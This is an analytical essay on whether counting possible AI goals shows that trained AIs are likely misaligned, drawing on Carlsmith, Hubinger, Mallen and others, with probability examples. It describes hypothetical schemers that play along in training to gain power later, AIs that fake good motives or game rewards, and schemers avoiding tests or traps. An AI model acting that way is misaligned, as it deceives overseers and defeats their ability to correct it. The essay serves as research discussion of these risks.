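The second reply is that an AI pursuing a goal looks for extreme cases, while a face generator produces typical ones. An AI might judge a million possible futures correctly except for 100 bad ones, which it rates above all the rest. Someone who checked its judgement on futures picked at random would find a mistake about once in 10,000 checks. But if the AI searches for the future with the highest rating, it will always choose one of the 100. Small errors can therefore be disastrous if the AI searches widely enough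 and nobody can stop it.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts this view for AIs that optimise the long-term future extremely hard, but thinks we should build a different kind. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to take rogue actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such an AI needs an aversion to those actions more than it needs the right picture of an ideal world. Carlsmith thinks its motives could be quite alien as long as it behaves safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would, but people still find them reliable enough to use.

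This target is larger, but an AI that also had long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its aversions didn't quite rule out. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs smarter than us. Yudkowsky and Soares would also prefer to aim first for AIs that accept correction, but they expect attempts to build them to fail. They agree that nobody has to list every human value, because designers could in principle make an AI pursue whatever people are trying to achieve, as long as it had the right idea of "people" and "trying". They don't think current methods can do this.

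The size of the target matters most when someone is aiming at it. An arrow that lands at random in a desert will almost certainly miss a target, whether the target is one metre wide or ten. But an archer whose arrows always land within five metres of the centre will often miss the one-metre target and never miss the ten-metre one. Similarly, tolerating more errors makes little difference to Arbital's random draw, but it could decide what happens with an AI that people have trained to be good.

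### Leaving people alive

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says there are still plenty of horses, even though we no longer need them for transport, because some people like having them around. He agrees that an AI that liked having humans around would spare us, but thinks nobody knows how to make one. He then raises the objection that an AI would probably care about us at least a tiny bit, enough to leave us alone, and calls this a common intuition.

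An AI that cared about us only slightly might still spare us, because doing so could take very little of its resources. If it surrounded the sun with solar panels (a Dyson sphere), leaving a hole so that sunlight still reached the Earth would give up less than a billionth of the energy. One contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* argues that people do care slightly about weaker creatures, including what cows themselves want, and wouldn't kill cows for arbitrarily small gains. Cows are a mixed precedent, though, since people kill hundreds of millions of them a year.

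Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will pick up a fondness for humans from their surroundings. Even if one did, they expect its other preferences to interfere. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to alter them first. It might also care in the wrong way, for example by granting every wish without safeguards, so that humanity died out as soon as one person wished for it. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

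In some of these examples, humanity misses a good future but survives. People who had to live by the values of the 2020s would still be alive. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that very few kinds of slight caring lead to a "wonderful future", which could be true even if many kinds lead to survival. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity ended up in a small enclosure while an AI used the rest of the universe, but that would not be the extinction in their book's title.

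Another contributor to the discussion of slightly nice AIs thinks an AI's niceness depends on how it goes wrong. An AI that ends up with arbitrary goals will place no value on human welfare, and a superintelligence would have no need to trade or compromise with us. If competition between companies leads them to build AIs that are only partly what they intended, those AIs are more likely to care about people alongside other things, and might leave the hole in the sphere.

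## The view that goals are aimed at and not drawn at random

An AI that only partly matches what a company intended still comes from an attempt to build something in particular. In the lottery comparison, the company is trying to influence which ticket is drawn.

An early commenter on Armstrong's draft paper objected that a superintelligence comes out of a long technological effort by people who want something from it, and isn't a random sample of possible minds. Its goals will therefore probably derive from those people's goals. Dangerous minds also have causes, such as the deliberate choice or small error of aim that wedrifid mentioned.

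Armstrong largely agreed. He expected the orthogonality thesis to narrow as people learned how AIs would work and what their designers would want from them. Just before building the first superintelligent AI, people could still in theory give it any goal, but the most likely result would be either the goal they wanted or some specific error. Until then, he argued, nearly every goal remains open because we don't know enough to rule it out.

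People who choose an AI's goals may choose bad ones. A 2016 reply to Yudkowsky on the economics site Econlib calls it plausible that some AIs will be dangerously un-nice, but only because many governments will deliberately make them that way. It adds that this is no scarier than the un-nice governments we already have. The process that produces an AI's goals can also be far from random without anyone choosing them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* describes competition between AIs that would favour neither human morality nor paperclips.

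### Selection pressure in bits

Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, yet people build cars all the time. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses this comparison, which he first heard from Ben Garfinkel, to show why it is a mistake to count possibilities without considering how hard people are selecting among them.

Carlsmith gives a numerical example. Suppose there are 2^100 unwanted goals, or about 10^30, for every wanted one. (The unwanted goals in his example belong to schemers, AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later.) A random draw would almost never produce a wanted goal. But training proceeds by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments to the network. If each adjustment is worth one bit, halving the unwanted goals and keeping the wanted ones, the two kinds are equally common after 100 adjustments, and after 110 there are about a thousand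 wanted goals for each unwanted one. A very large training run may involve more than a million adjustments. Carlsmith says he made up the ratio, so the example is not evidence of how common bad goals are. It shows that a small part of a training run could be enough to overcome a very large ratio.

The game of twenty questions works for the same reason. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one thing from about a million, and 100 would pick out one from 10^30. Carlsmith borrows a second illustration from the researcher Mark Xu. Almost nobody is named Joseph Carlsmith, but people believe him when he introduces himself. If one person in a million had that name, people would need more than 20 bits of evidence to be convinced, and a few words of introduction provide it.

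### Pressure on the wrong thing

Selection pressure helps only where training rewards the two kinds of goal differently. Suppose an employer gives 1,024 applicants a typing test and hires the fastest. That is ten bits of selection pressure, but if honest and dishonest people type equally fast, the new employee is no more likely to be honest than an applicant picked at random.

We can put this condition into Carlsmith's example. Let r be how many times likelier a training step is to keep a wanted goal than an unwanted one. If the steps are independent, then after n of them

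odds of a wanted goal = 2^(−100) × r^n.

When r is 2, the odds reach one to one after 100 steps, as before. When r is 1.01, so that each step favours wanted goals by 1%, it takes about 7,000 steps. Over a million steps, even an advantage of one part in 10,000 would be more than enough. But when r is exactly 1, the odds never change. This is the case for goals that lead to identical behaviour in training, because they earn the same reward.

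Real training steps aren't independent. Many of them cover the same material, and once an AI has learned everything that a set of examples can teach it, repeating them adds little. The formula therefore overstates the effect of small advantages, but it still explains why Carlsmith cares so much about whether schemers perform slightly worse. A schemer has to work out that behaving well serves its plans, and watch for a chance to stop. If this extra thinking lowers its reward, more training pressure will work against it, unless the reduction is too small to affect training.

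The pressure can also push the wrong way. Carlsmith expects AIs trained on careless human feedback to fake good motives in various ways, because such feedback rewards this. In the formula, r is then below 1, and each further step makes matters worse.

Carlsmith also warns against assuming that training treats every goal alike just because we don't know which goals it tends to produce. Suppose Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob picks at random, he will probably eat Chinese food. But he may prefer Mexican food and go to a Mexican restaurant, so someone who doesn't know his tastes shouldn't put the odds of Chinese food at ten to one. The number of restaurants still matters a little, because a cuisine with more of them has more chances to include an outstanding one.

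### A toy model of aim and error

So far, each goal has been either wanted or unwanted. In practice, designers may get most of a goal right and some of it wrong. A simple model with made-up numbers shows how much that matters.

Suppose a goal has 100 features, such as the weight it gives to honesty or to human survival. The goal is acceptable only if every feature lands within a certain distance of its target, called the tolerance. The designers aim at the target for each feature but miss by a random amount. These errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The typical error is one standard deviation, and about 68% of errors are smaller than that. The last row of the table shows what happens without aiming, when each feature is equally likely to land anywhere in a range of which one tenth is acceptable.

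| Typical error | One feature acceptable | All 100 acceptable | Between 1 and 10 features wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | about 3 in 10^17 | almost never |
| Half the tolerance | 95.4% | about 1% | 98% |
| A third of the tolerance | 99.7% | 76% | 24% |
| A quarter of the tolerance | 99.99% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| No aim (uniform draw) | 10% | 1 in 10^100 | almost never |

The third column is the second raised to the 100th power. When the typical error falls from half the tolerance to a third of it, the chance of complete success rises from about 1% to 76%. Under the uniform draw, the chance is 10^(−100) in both cases.

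If each feature could land anywhere in a range a hundred times as wide, the chance that a uniform draw succeeds would fall to 1 in 10^300. The other four rows would stay the same, because designers who aim never consider most of the space, so their chance of success depends on their precision and not on the size of the space.

The number of features makes some difference. With 1,000 features and a typical error of a third of the tolerance, the chance of complete success drops from 76% to about 7%. Reducing the error to a quarter of the tolerance raises it to 94%. So if human values are complex, designers need better aim, but in this model ten times as many features doesn't require aim that is ten times better.

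Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal. One is that the errors centre on the target. A rifle with a bent sight violates this assumption because it misses in the same direction every time, and a steadier hand doesn't correct the error. Training that rewards flattery has the same problem, since more of it produces a more skilled flatterer.

The other assumption is that the errors are independent. One mistake could instead shift all 100 features together, for example if the designers misunderstood what people want in general. Then either every feature is acceptable or none is. With a typical error of half the tolerance, the chance of complete success would be 95%, compared with 1% for independent errors. If the features came in ten groups of ten, with one shared error per group, it would be 63%. The average number of wrong features is the same in all three cases, between four and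 five. Correlated errors concentrate the wrong features in fewer attempts, so complete success is more likely but a failed attempt is much worse.

If training moves an AI to the nearest goal that earns full reward, Carlsmith worries that a kind of goal could be more likely to result simply because there are more goals of that kind. By analogy, suppose 99 Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant are scattered at random around your house. The Mexican restaurant is as likely to be close as any given Chinese one, but it has only a 1% chance of being the nearest. Carlsmith notes that this argument weakens if the locations are correlated, as when the Chinese restaurants are all in the same neighbourhood. If all 99 were side by side, the Mexican restaurant would have about a 50% chance of being the nearest.

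He thinks schemers' goals may be bunched together, because an AI that cares only about its current task would have to start caring about what happens afterwards to have any of them. If that change is difficult, all of these goals would be harder to reach, however many there are.

### Whether a near miss is worse than a wide one

Even if designers aim at particular goals, coming closer to the target may not always be better. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, a 2012 forum post, argues that the truly monstrous AIs are close in design to friendly AI (FAI). In one example, an AI loves humanity but decides, after reasoning too long for us to follow, to put us down like a sick old dog. It releases a virus that makes everyone blissfully happy until they die. The writer finds it hard to think of a flaw in friendliness that wouldn't be horrifying.

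The post also argues that missing the intended goals by a wide margin might be less deadly than people think. Evolution was not aimed at friendliness, yet it produced humans, who sign treaties to protect whales. This is weak evidence, since it is a single case and humans have also driven many other species to extinction.

An essay on Reducing Suffering, a site about preventing suffering on a vast scale, describes two kinds of near miss. In the first, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error flips the sign and it tries to make the worst future it can. A more accurate description of human values makes this result worse. In the second, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of happiness is slightly wrong, and it creates enormous numbers of minds with severe depression or other mental illnesses. An AI that wanted paperclips would have no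 reason to try to make the worst possible future or to fill the universe with happy creatures.

Reversals like the first do happen when people give each other instructions. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email that hackers had sent. The employee who answered called it "a legitimate email", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers got into Podesta's account. The essay points out that this small mistake did far more harm than a reply of gibberish, which would have done none.

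The essay compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, which economists use to show that tax rates of 0% and 100% would both raise no money. Nobody gets close enough to human values for a near miss without any work on alignment, and nobody misses if the work is perfect. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so more precision increases the risk before that peak and reduces it afterward. The last column of the table shows the same pattern. As the typical error shrinks from the full tolerance to a quarter of it, the chance of getting between one and ten features wrong rises from almost nothing to 98%, then falls to 24% and then to 0.6%.

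How bad a near miss is depends on which features are wrong, and the essay leaves open whether near misses are worse overall. An AI that is nearly right might know enough to avoid the most extreme agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating minds in unbearable pain if that helped it make paperclips. Sign errors also have ordinary remedies, such as having independent teams write the same goal and compare the results. The essay recommends research aimed at avoiding near misses, which should do more good than changing the total amount of alignment research.

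In reply to a restatement of the 2012 post's argument, another reader objected that people aren't reliable enough to get that close to a friendly AI, and are far more likely to build one that just kills us. The disagreement is over how close people are likely to get. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said he would like to know how the AIs that are worse than paperclip maximisers are distributed around the friendly ones, and how much extra effort it would take to get past them. He thought people would have to learn this by trying to build the systems, not through armchair philosophy.

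### Whether anyone knows how to aim

Some people accept that what matters is the ability to aim at a goal, but say that we don't have that ability. In the comments on Armstrong's draft, one reader said that if agents that don't value rationality are dangerous, the obvious remedy is to build ones that do. The reader compared MIRI to someone who learns that cars without brakes are dangerous and wants to lower the speed limit to 10 miles an hour, while everyone else just builds cars with brakes. Another reader asked how to build an agent that values rationality, and said that if it is as simple as fitting brakes, it shouldn't be difficult to describe how.

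A company can want a safe product without knowing how to make one. But engineers have often managed without a full theory by trying things and keeping what worked, and AI companies do this when they train a model, test it and correct the problems they find.

Yudkowsky explained in the conversation with Muehlhauser why this doesn't reassure him. If he drew from a barrel 1,000 times without a failure, he would trust the next draw as long as the barrel's contents stayed the same. But he said that an AI that has passed 10,000 simulations faces different conditions when it acts in the real world. He expected the change to be especially large for a superintelligence, which would have options that nobody could have tested beforehand.

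The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt disagreed, because he thought a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before wouldn't function well enough to be dangerous. He said that no single small part of a human brain makes decisions alone, and that brains don't give good advice 10,000 times and then propose something ruinous. Yudkowsky answered that brains do go wrong outside the conditions they evolved in, such as when people are surrounded by high-fructose corn syrup. Both have a point, since people in rich countries eat badly but mostly still feed their children. We can't infer from either example how large an AI's errors would be.

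To estimate the chance of success, we need to know how precise current methods are. In the toy model, reducing the typical error from half the tolerance to a quarter raises the chance of success from about 1% to 99.4%. Someone who knows the precision of current methods only to within a factor of two therefore has little reason to be confident of either success or failure. Carlsmith thinks that unless our understanding improves, we will face an AI that earns high reward because it wants something, and our most basic answer to why wanting it leads to high reward will be "we don't know". He calls this unacceptable, especially if many dangerous goals would earn the same reward.

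## The view that the count should cover only goals that fit the training

Further rewards won't favour a good goal over a dangerous one if both would earn the same amount. A newer version of the argument from possible minds starts from this problem. Its defenders count only training-compatible goals, meaning those that would have produced the behaviour rewarded in training. This excludes goals that training would have removed, such as a desire to end every answer with a poem. They then ask which of the remaining goals an AI probably has, given that it did well in training.

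Trainers reward an AI for what it does and usually can't see why it does it. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, many different goals can lead to the same behaviour, so an AI that behaves well in training might act very differently elsewhere.

Much simpler systems have the same problem. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk from 2022, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger describes an image classifier that learns from two kinds of shape, one always blue and the other always red. Sorting by either shape or colour would get every training picture right. Swapping the colours shows that the classifier learned to sort by colour. Since both rules fit the training pictures, the result must come from an inductive bias, a tendency of the learning method to favour one solution over others that fit equally well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*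 (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies this to goals: several are consistent with the rewards, and inductive biases determine which of them the AI pursues in new situations.

### Why a schemer's goal can be almost anything

Prisoners who want to rob a bank, open a bakery or see their grandchildren all have a good reason to behave well until a parole board releases them. The board can't tell from a spotless record which of these a prisoner wants, or whether he simply believes in obeying rules. But a prisoner who cares only about getting even with his cellmate tonight will probably spoil his record.

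A schemer behaves well for the same reason as the would-be robber. The term "schemer" comes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared people training an AI to a child who inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please the child, and the schemers want control of the company for their own purposes.

Carlsmith says an AI must meet three conditions before it can scheme. It must understand that people are training it, care about what happens after the current episode (the period over which training pushes it to earn reward), and expect that doing well in training will help it gain power later. If it meets all three, the details of its goal hardly matter, because power is useful for nearly any long-term goal.

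Imagine an AI that wants gold coins. It could grab ten now, but its trainers would notice and train the desire out of it. If it plays along instead, it has a probability p of controlling a million coins later. It expects more coins from playing along if p × 1,000,000 is greater than 10, so any chance better than one in 100,000 is enough. The calculation is the same for an AI that wants stamps. But an AI that cares only about coins in the current episode gains nothing from a million later, so it takes the ten.

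Some long-term goals don't lead to scheming. An AI whose overriding goal was never to deceive anyone couldn't scheme without violating that goal, and an AI with modest goals might have little use for power.

Playing along also has to preserve the AI's goal. In the usual story, a schemer earns high reward so that training won't change its goal. Its performance then no longer depends on whether it wants coins or stamps. Hubinger infers that training will have almost no tendency to change the goal, so the goal stays fixed. Carlsmith, who credits the objection to Katja Grace, points out that nothing keeps the goal fixed either, so it might drift from one long-term goal to another. An AI that expects its goal to drift has less reason to protect it by playing along.

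Carlsmith also considers schemers that don't need to protect their exact goals. For example, they might value their own survival even if their values change, or want AIs in general to have power. But some of these stories require much more specific goals, which weakens the claim that almost any goal could lead to scheming.

### Hubinger's version

Hubinger calls scheming "deceptive alignment". He distinguishes it from ordinary falsehood, as when a language model that could write correct code copies a mistake people often make. He assumes that trainers will eventually use tasks so hard and varied that an AI can't do well without fully understanding what they want. For instance, an AI that just ran to the side of the screen where the coins usually were would fail when someone moved the coins.

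Three kinds of AI could pass such training. Hubinger explains them with an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and the mathematician Blaise Pascal all follow it perfectly, but for different reasons. Jesus has the same values as God. Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and he studies it to find out what that is. Pascal would rather be doing something else, but he is afraid of going to hell.

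Hubinger then counts them. There is only one Christ, because there is only one way to have exactly God's values. There are more Luthers, because they can find their instructions in different places, such as two copies of the same Bible. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal, as long as he expects punishment for disobedience. So it should take fewer bits to pick out some Pascal than to pick out the Christ.

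Suppose that out of about a million equally likely designs (2^20), one is a Christ, 16 are Luthers, 32,768 are Pascals, and the rest fail in training. Finding the Christ takes 20 bits of selection, a Luther 16, and a Pascal five. After training removes the failures, 99.95% of the remaining designs are Pascals.

There is only one Christ if we count goals, but there are many if we count minds, because Yampolskiy's trick of changing a mind's favourite number works on Christs as well as on Pascals. The argument works only if Pascals are more common by whatever measure matches what training does, and listing their possible goals doesn't show that they are.

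Hubinger also gives a version in which the result depends on the order in which an AI learns things. Early in training, the AI has rough goals that mostly match what its trainers want. Training then has three ways to improve it:

- It can make a Christ by perfecting the rough goals before the AI learns that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because each refinement of a goal brings less improvement than the last, and an AI on hard tasks gains more from learning about the world.
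- It can make a Luther by replacing the rough goals with a desire to do whatever the trainers want. The difficulty is specifying whose wishes count and where to find them. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a similar problem if the first thing it sees is a person.
- It can make a Pascal by extending the rough goals into the future, so that the AI wants coins forever and not just in this episode. The AI can then work out for itself that it should play along, and everything it knows about its trainers' wishes improves its performance.

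Hubinger thinks the route to a Pascal is the shortest, partly because any rough goal will do as a starting point. But Carlsmith points out that each step of gradient descent has to improve performance. It isn't clear that a series of such steps leads from an AI with short-term goals to a schemer, because half of a plan to gain power might earn no extra reward.

Hubinger sees some hope in the fact that schemers need extra reasoning, but he doubts that developers will train AIs to minimise computation, because he expects such AIs to do worse on new problems.

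He thinks current methods probably favour schemers, whether or not the order of learning matters. He describes us as some number of bits "underwater", but doesn't know whether that number is closer to ten or 10,000. Ten bits might need only a modest change to training, while 10,000 might require completely different methods. Further examples of good behaviour can't supply the missing bits, because all three kinds of AI already behave perfectly. He suggests using tools that show what is happening inside a network, and using them early, before it becomes a schemer and has a reason to hide. If trainers catch a schemer with a trap and then retrain it, he expects it to become more careful instead of more honest.

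Hubinger warns that this is a simplified story and expects real AIs to be mixtures. He thinks people are mixtures too.

### The strict and hazy counting arguments

Carlsmith divides the AIs that could do well into four kinds. If trainers reward an AI for getting gold coins in each episode, it could be:

- a training saint, which wants gold coins in the episode;
- an AI that wants something else, but something so closely tied to gold coins that pursuing it gets them;
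- a reward seeker, which wants the reward itself;
- a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and earns reward in order to gain power.

All the kinds except the schemer need fairly specific goals to do well. A schemer can have almost any goal, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it, so in some sense there are more schemers that do well than non-schemers.

The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, derives a probability directly from this. If 999 of 1,000 training-compatible goals belong to schemers, then without other information, the AI has a 99.9% chance of being a schemer.

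Carlsmith doesn't endorse this argument, because he isn't sure how to justify the last step. One possible justification is that training is equally likely to produce each AI on the list. But schemers differ from the others in ways that could affect training, such as how much they have to think before they act. Another is that we don't know which AIs training favours, so we should treat them all alike. But we also don't know which *kinds* of AI it favours. In the example of Bob's neighbourhood, treating all the restaurants alike gives ten-to-one odds that he ate Chinese food, while treating the two cuisines alike gives even odds. Critics add that similar reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks fail on new data.

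The researcher Mark Xu makes a related argument by counting objectives. A capable AI pursues many things, most of them as means to something else. So of all the AIs that pursue a particular objective, most probably pursue it as a means. Most people who work hard to earn money, for example, want it for what it buys. But trainers reward some objectives repeatedly, which could make an AI want them for their own sake. Xu's count doesn't include this effect.

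Carlsmith does find one version persuasive, the hazy counting argument. On this argument, there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids it. He contrasts scheming with the possibility that an AI does well because it wants its laboratory's staff to get raises. That possibility would also explain a perfect record, but Carlsmith doesn't give it significant weight because it requires one peculiar goal. The number of possible schemers is therefore a reason to take scheming seriously, but it doesn't determine how likely scheming is.

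We can make the difference clearer with a calculation that Carlsmith doesn't give. Let there be a million schemer goals for every other training-compatible goal, and let there be three theories of training. In one, training chooses goals in proportion to their number, so it almost always produces a schemer. In another, it is equally likely to produce a schemer or a non-schemer. In the last, it almost never produces a schemer. Someone who finds the theories equally plausible should give scheming a probability of about

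1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2.

Once there are many schemer goals, adding more makes little difference to the answer. Even with a trillion schemer goals for every other goal, the answer would still be a half. But someone who gave the theories probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70% would get 20%, so nearly all the disagreement is about how training works.

Carlsmith calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and would like someone to break it into parts that people could examine separately. He also worries that scheming seems to him to deserve substantial weight partly because the people around him take it seriously. If so, he is partly deferring to them in relying on the argument, and other people should treat his agreement as little extra evidence.

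Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 25% for an AI that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and comes from ordinary training methods. The estimate also accounts for reasons to expect honest AIs. For instance, before an AI understands that it is in training, it has no reason to play along, so training penalises long-term goals whenever they lead the AI to give up reward.

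### What Bayes's rule says about a good record

Bayes's rule tells us how to revise probabilities when we get new evidence. If G and H are two goals an AI might have, and D is its record in training, the rule says

P(G | D) / P(H | D) = (P(G) / P(H)) × (P(D | G) / P(D | H)).

The left side is the odds of G against H once we know the record. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which we assign before considering the record. The last fraction is how many times more likely the record is with goal G than with goal H. In this argument, the prior should reflect how strongly training tends towards each goal for reasons other than reward, so it should include the effect of inductive biases.

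Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about these tendencies, but both learn that an AI has a perfect record. The numbers in the table are made up.

| The AI's goal | Chance of a perfect record | Ann before | Ann after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What its designers intended | 100% | 1% | 10% | 6% | 60% |
| Reward for its own sake | 100% | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| A long-term goal that makes it scheme | 100% | 8% | 80% | 3% | 30% |
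| A goal that spoils its record | 0% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The evidence rules out the goals that would have spoiled the record, to which Ann and Ben had both given a total probability of 90%. It makes the intended goal and scheming each ten times as likely as before, so their ratio stays the same. Ann still thinks scheming is eight times as likely as the intended goal, and Ben still thinks the intended goal is twice as likely as scheming.

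A longer perfect record wouldn't bring them closer to agreement, because each new success multiplies the odds by 1. For the same reason, Ann can't cite the AI's good behaviour as evidence that it is scheming. To settle their disagreement, they need evidence that is more likely under one goal than another, such as from a look inside the network or a test in which a schemer would act differently from an honest AI.

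The number of goals enters through the prior. If there are N schemer goals, each with an average prior probability of s, and one intended goal with a prior probability of a, then a perfect record leaves

odds of a schemer = N × s/a.

The strict counting argument assumes that each schemer goal is as likely as the intended goal, so a million schemer goals give odds of a million to one in favor of a schemer. If each schemer goal is instead a millionth as likely as the intended one, the odds are even. Counting only goals that fit the training rules out the rest, but a perfect training record doesn't show how likely each schemer goal is relative to the intended one.

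### When some goals earn more reward than others

Real goals may not all produce equally good training records. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen 2025) restates the debate in a way that separates the effect of reward from the prior. It predicts that training favours motives that lead to behaviour which causes training to strengthen those motives. The motives that do best include wanting reward, scheming, and a patchwork of narrow habits and desires that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

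The goal that the designers intended may not fit the training. If trainers sometimes reward cheating by mistake, an AI that always follows their instructions will get less reward than one that cheats. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes such loopholes as very common and hard to avoid, and concludes that training will probably reward some misaligned goal. If the intended goal is only half as likely as scheming to produce the record that Ann sees, her odds that the AI is a schemer rise from 8:1 to 16:1.

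Schemers can also lose reward by trying to escape too early or by mistaking a trap for a real opportunity. If this gives them a one-in-four chance of a perfect record, while the intended goal still guarantees one, Ann's odds fall from 8:1 to 2:1.

Carlsmith compares training to a house buyer who searches very hard for the cheapest house but also has tastes we don't understand. Carlsmith would look at the prices first to guess which house the buyer chose. Similarly, we might learn more by asking whether schemers earn more or less reward than by counting them.

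But a goal that earns less reward can still be the more likely one, because training is rarely thorough enough to find the behaviour that earns the most. Mallen notes that many current models probably finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them. If one goal has a prior probability of 1% and is certain to produce the record we see, while another has a prior of 50% and a 10% chance of producing it, the second is still five times as likely as the first given that record.

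Mallen treats the large number of schemer goals as one of several influences on the prior. Another is imitation of human writing, which AIs learn in the first stage of training. An AI may also be more likely to adopt the intended goal if its developers have described that goal to it clearly. More training would eventually overwhelm some of these influences, but might strengthen others. For example, a schemer that spends long enough doing nothing but earning reward might lose the unused parts of its plan and end up wanting reward for its own sake.

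Companies also test their AIs before releasing them, and may discard or retrain the ones that behave badly. Mallen thinks this works better against reward seekers than against schemers. Developers can offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful, and a reward seeker will accept even if this reveals that it is a reward seeker. A schemer that wants to be released has a reason to refuse.

A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that AIs may change their motives after training, by reflecting on them or sharing memories with one another. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than directly from natural selection, and AIs might be similar. The post says that reflection and deliberation, which the original model left out, may turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. If so, someone who knew an AI's goal at the end of training couldn't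 be sure the AI would keep it.

### What the newer argument gains and what it inherits

The older and newer arguments differ in what they count and in what they need to assume:

| | Counting all possible goals | Counting training-compatible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Why good intentions may not be enough | No known method selects precisely enough | Good behaviour doesn't separate the goals that remain |
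| What the AI must be like | Able to reshape the world | Aware of its training, concerned with the long term and able to gain by playing along |
| What follows if the argument works | The AI probably has an unacceptable goal | The AI is probably a schemer (strict) or has a substantial chance of being one (hazy) |

The newer argument is better mainly because people who use it can accept that training is powerful, so the comparison with car parts doesn't refute it as easily. Carlsmith presents it as a reason to think that the selection will still fall short. It also explains why an AI that has passed every test might still be dangerous.

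But the newer argument also requires more of the AI, which can't scheme unless it knows it is in training. An AI without that knowledge can still have a terrible goal, so an objection to the newer argument may leave other dangers untouched. Carlsmith notes that an AI that wants only reward might also fake good motives or try to take control, especially if its episodes are long. Even a training saint could be dangerous if its trainers reward a bad goal.

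Both arguments assume that AIs have final goals, which some researchers doubt. Carlsmith acknowledges that they also need a measure, because the set of possible goals seems to be infinite. He adds that a neural network on a real computer has only a finite number of possible settings, so in principle we could count those instead. But this would weight each goal by the number of settings that produce it, and one goal might have trillions of times as many as another.

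## Whether "most possible minds" has a meaning

Going from "most possible goals are bad" to "an AI's goal will probably be bad" assumes that the possible goals are roughly equally likely. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. The man with the lottery ticket misapplied this principle. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, says it seems close to true by definition, because if you have no reason to prefer A to B, you have as much reason to believe one as the other.

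The principle has had some successes. *Indifference* (van Fraassen 1989) describes how the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli applied it to the planets in the 1730s. The orbits of the six planets then known all lie within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator, although an orbit could tilt by up to 90 degrees. Bernoulli gave each planet a 7.5/90 = 1/12 chance of lying so close, so the chance for all six was (1/12)^6, or about three in ten million. He concluded that the arrangement was not due to chance. This resembles the argument about possible goals, except that Bernoulli was explaining an arrangement he already knew existed.

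The naturalist Buffon calculated that a needle dropped on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart has a 1/π (about 32%) chance of crossing a line. Many repeated trials have closely matched this prediction. But Buffon assumed that every angle of the needle was equally likely. If we instead assume that the distance the needle spans at right angles to the lines is equally likely to be anything from zero to the needle's full length, the same method gives 25%.

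### Cubes and chords

Van Fraassen's clearest example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. We want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm, and we know nothing else about the factory. The answer depends on which quantity we are indifferent about:

| Quantity | Possible values | Values that count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | up to 2 cm | up to 1 cm | 1/2 |
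| Area of a face | up to 4 cm² | up to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | up to 8 cm³ | up to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

A cube with a side of at most 1 cm has a face of at most 1 cm² and a volume of at most 1 cm³. All three rows therefore describe the same event, so at most one of the probabilities can be right.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published a similar problem in the 19th century. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle. Then choose a random chord, which is a straight line that joins two points on the circle. How likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides? If the circle has a radius of 10 cm, each side of the triangle passes 5 cm from the centre, so the chord is longer if it passes closer than that. Bertrand gave three ways to choose it:

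- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point, the corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer if the second point falls on the arc opposite, so the probability is 1/3.
- Pick the chord's distance from the centre at random, between 0 and 10 cm. It is longer if the distance is under 5 cm, so the probability is 1/2.
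- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. It has to fall in an inner circle of radius 5 cm, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand thought this showed that the question was badly posed, and many later writers have agreed that "at random" means nothing until someone specifies a method. Van Fraassen points out that this response gives up the principle of indifference. People wanted the principle so that they could assign probabilities when they lacked information. If someone first has to tell us which quantity to spread the probability over, we no longer need the principle.

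### Dividing up goals

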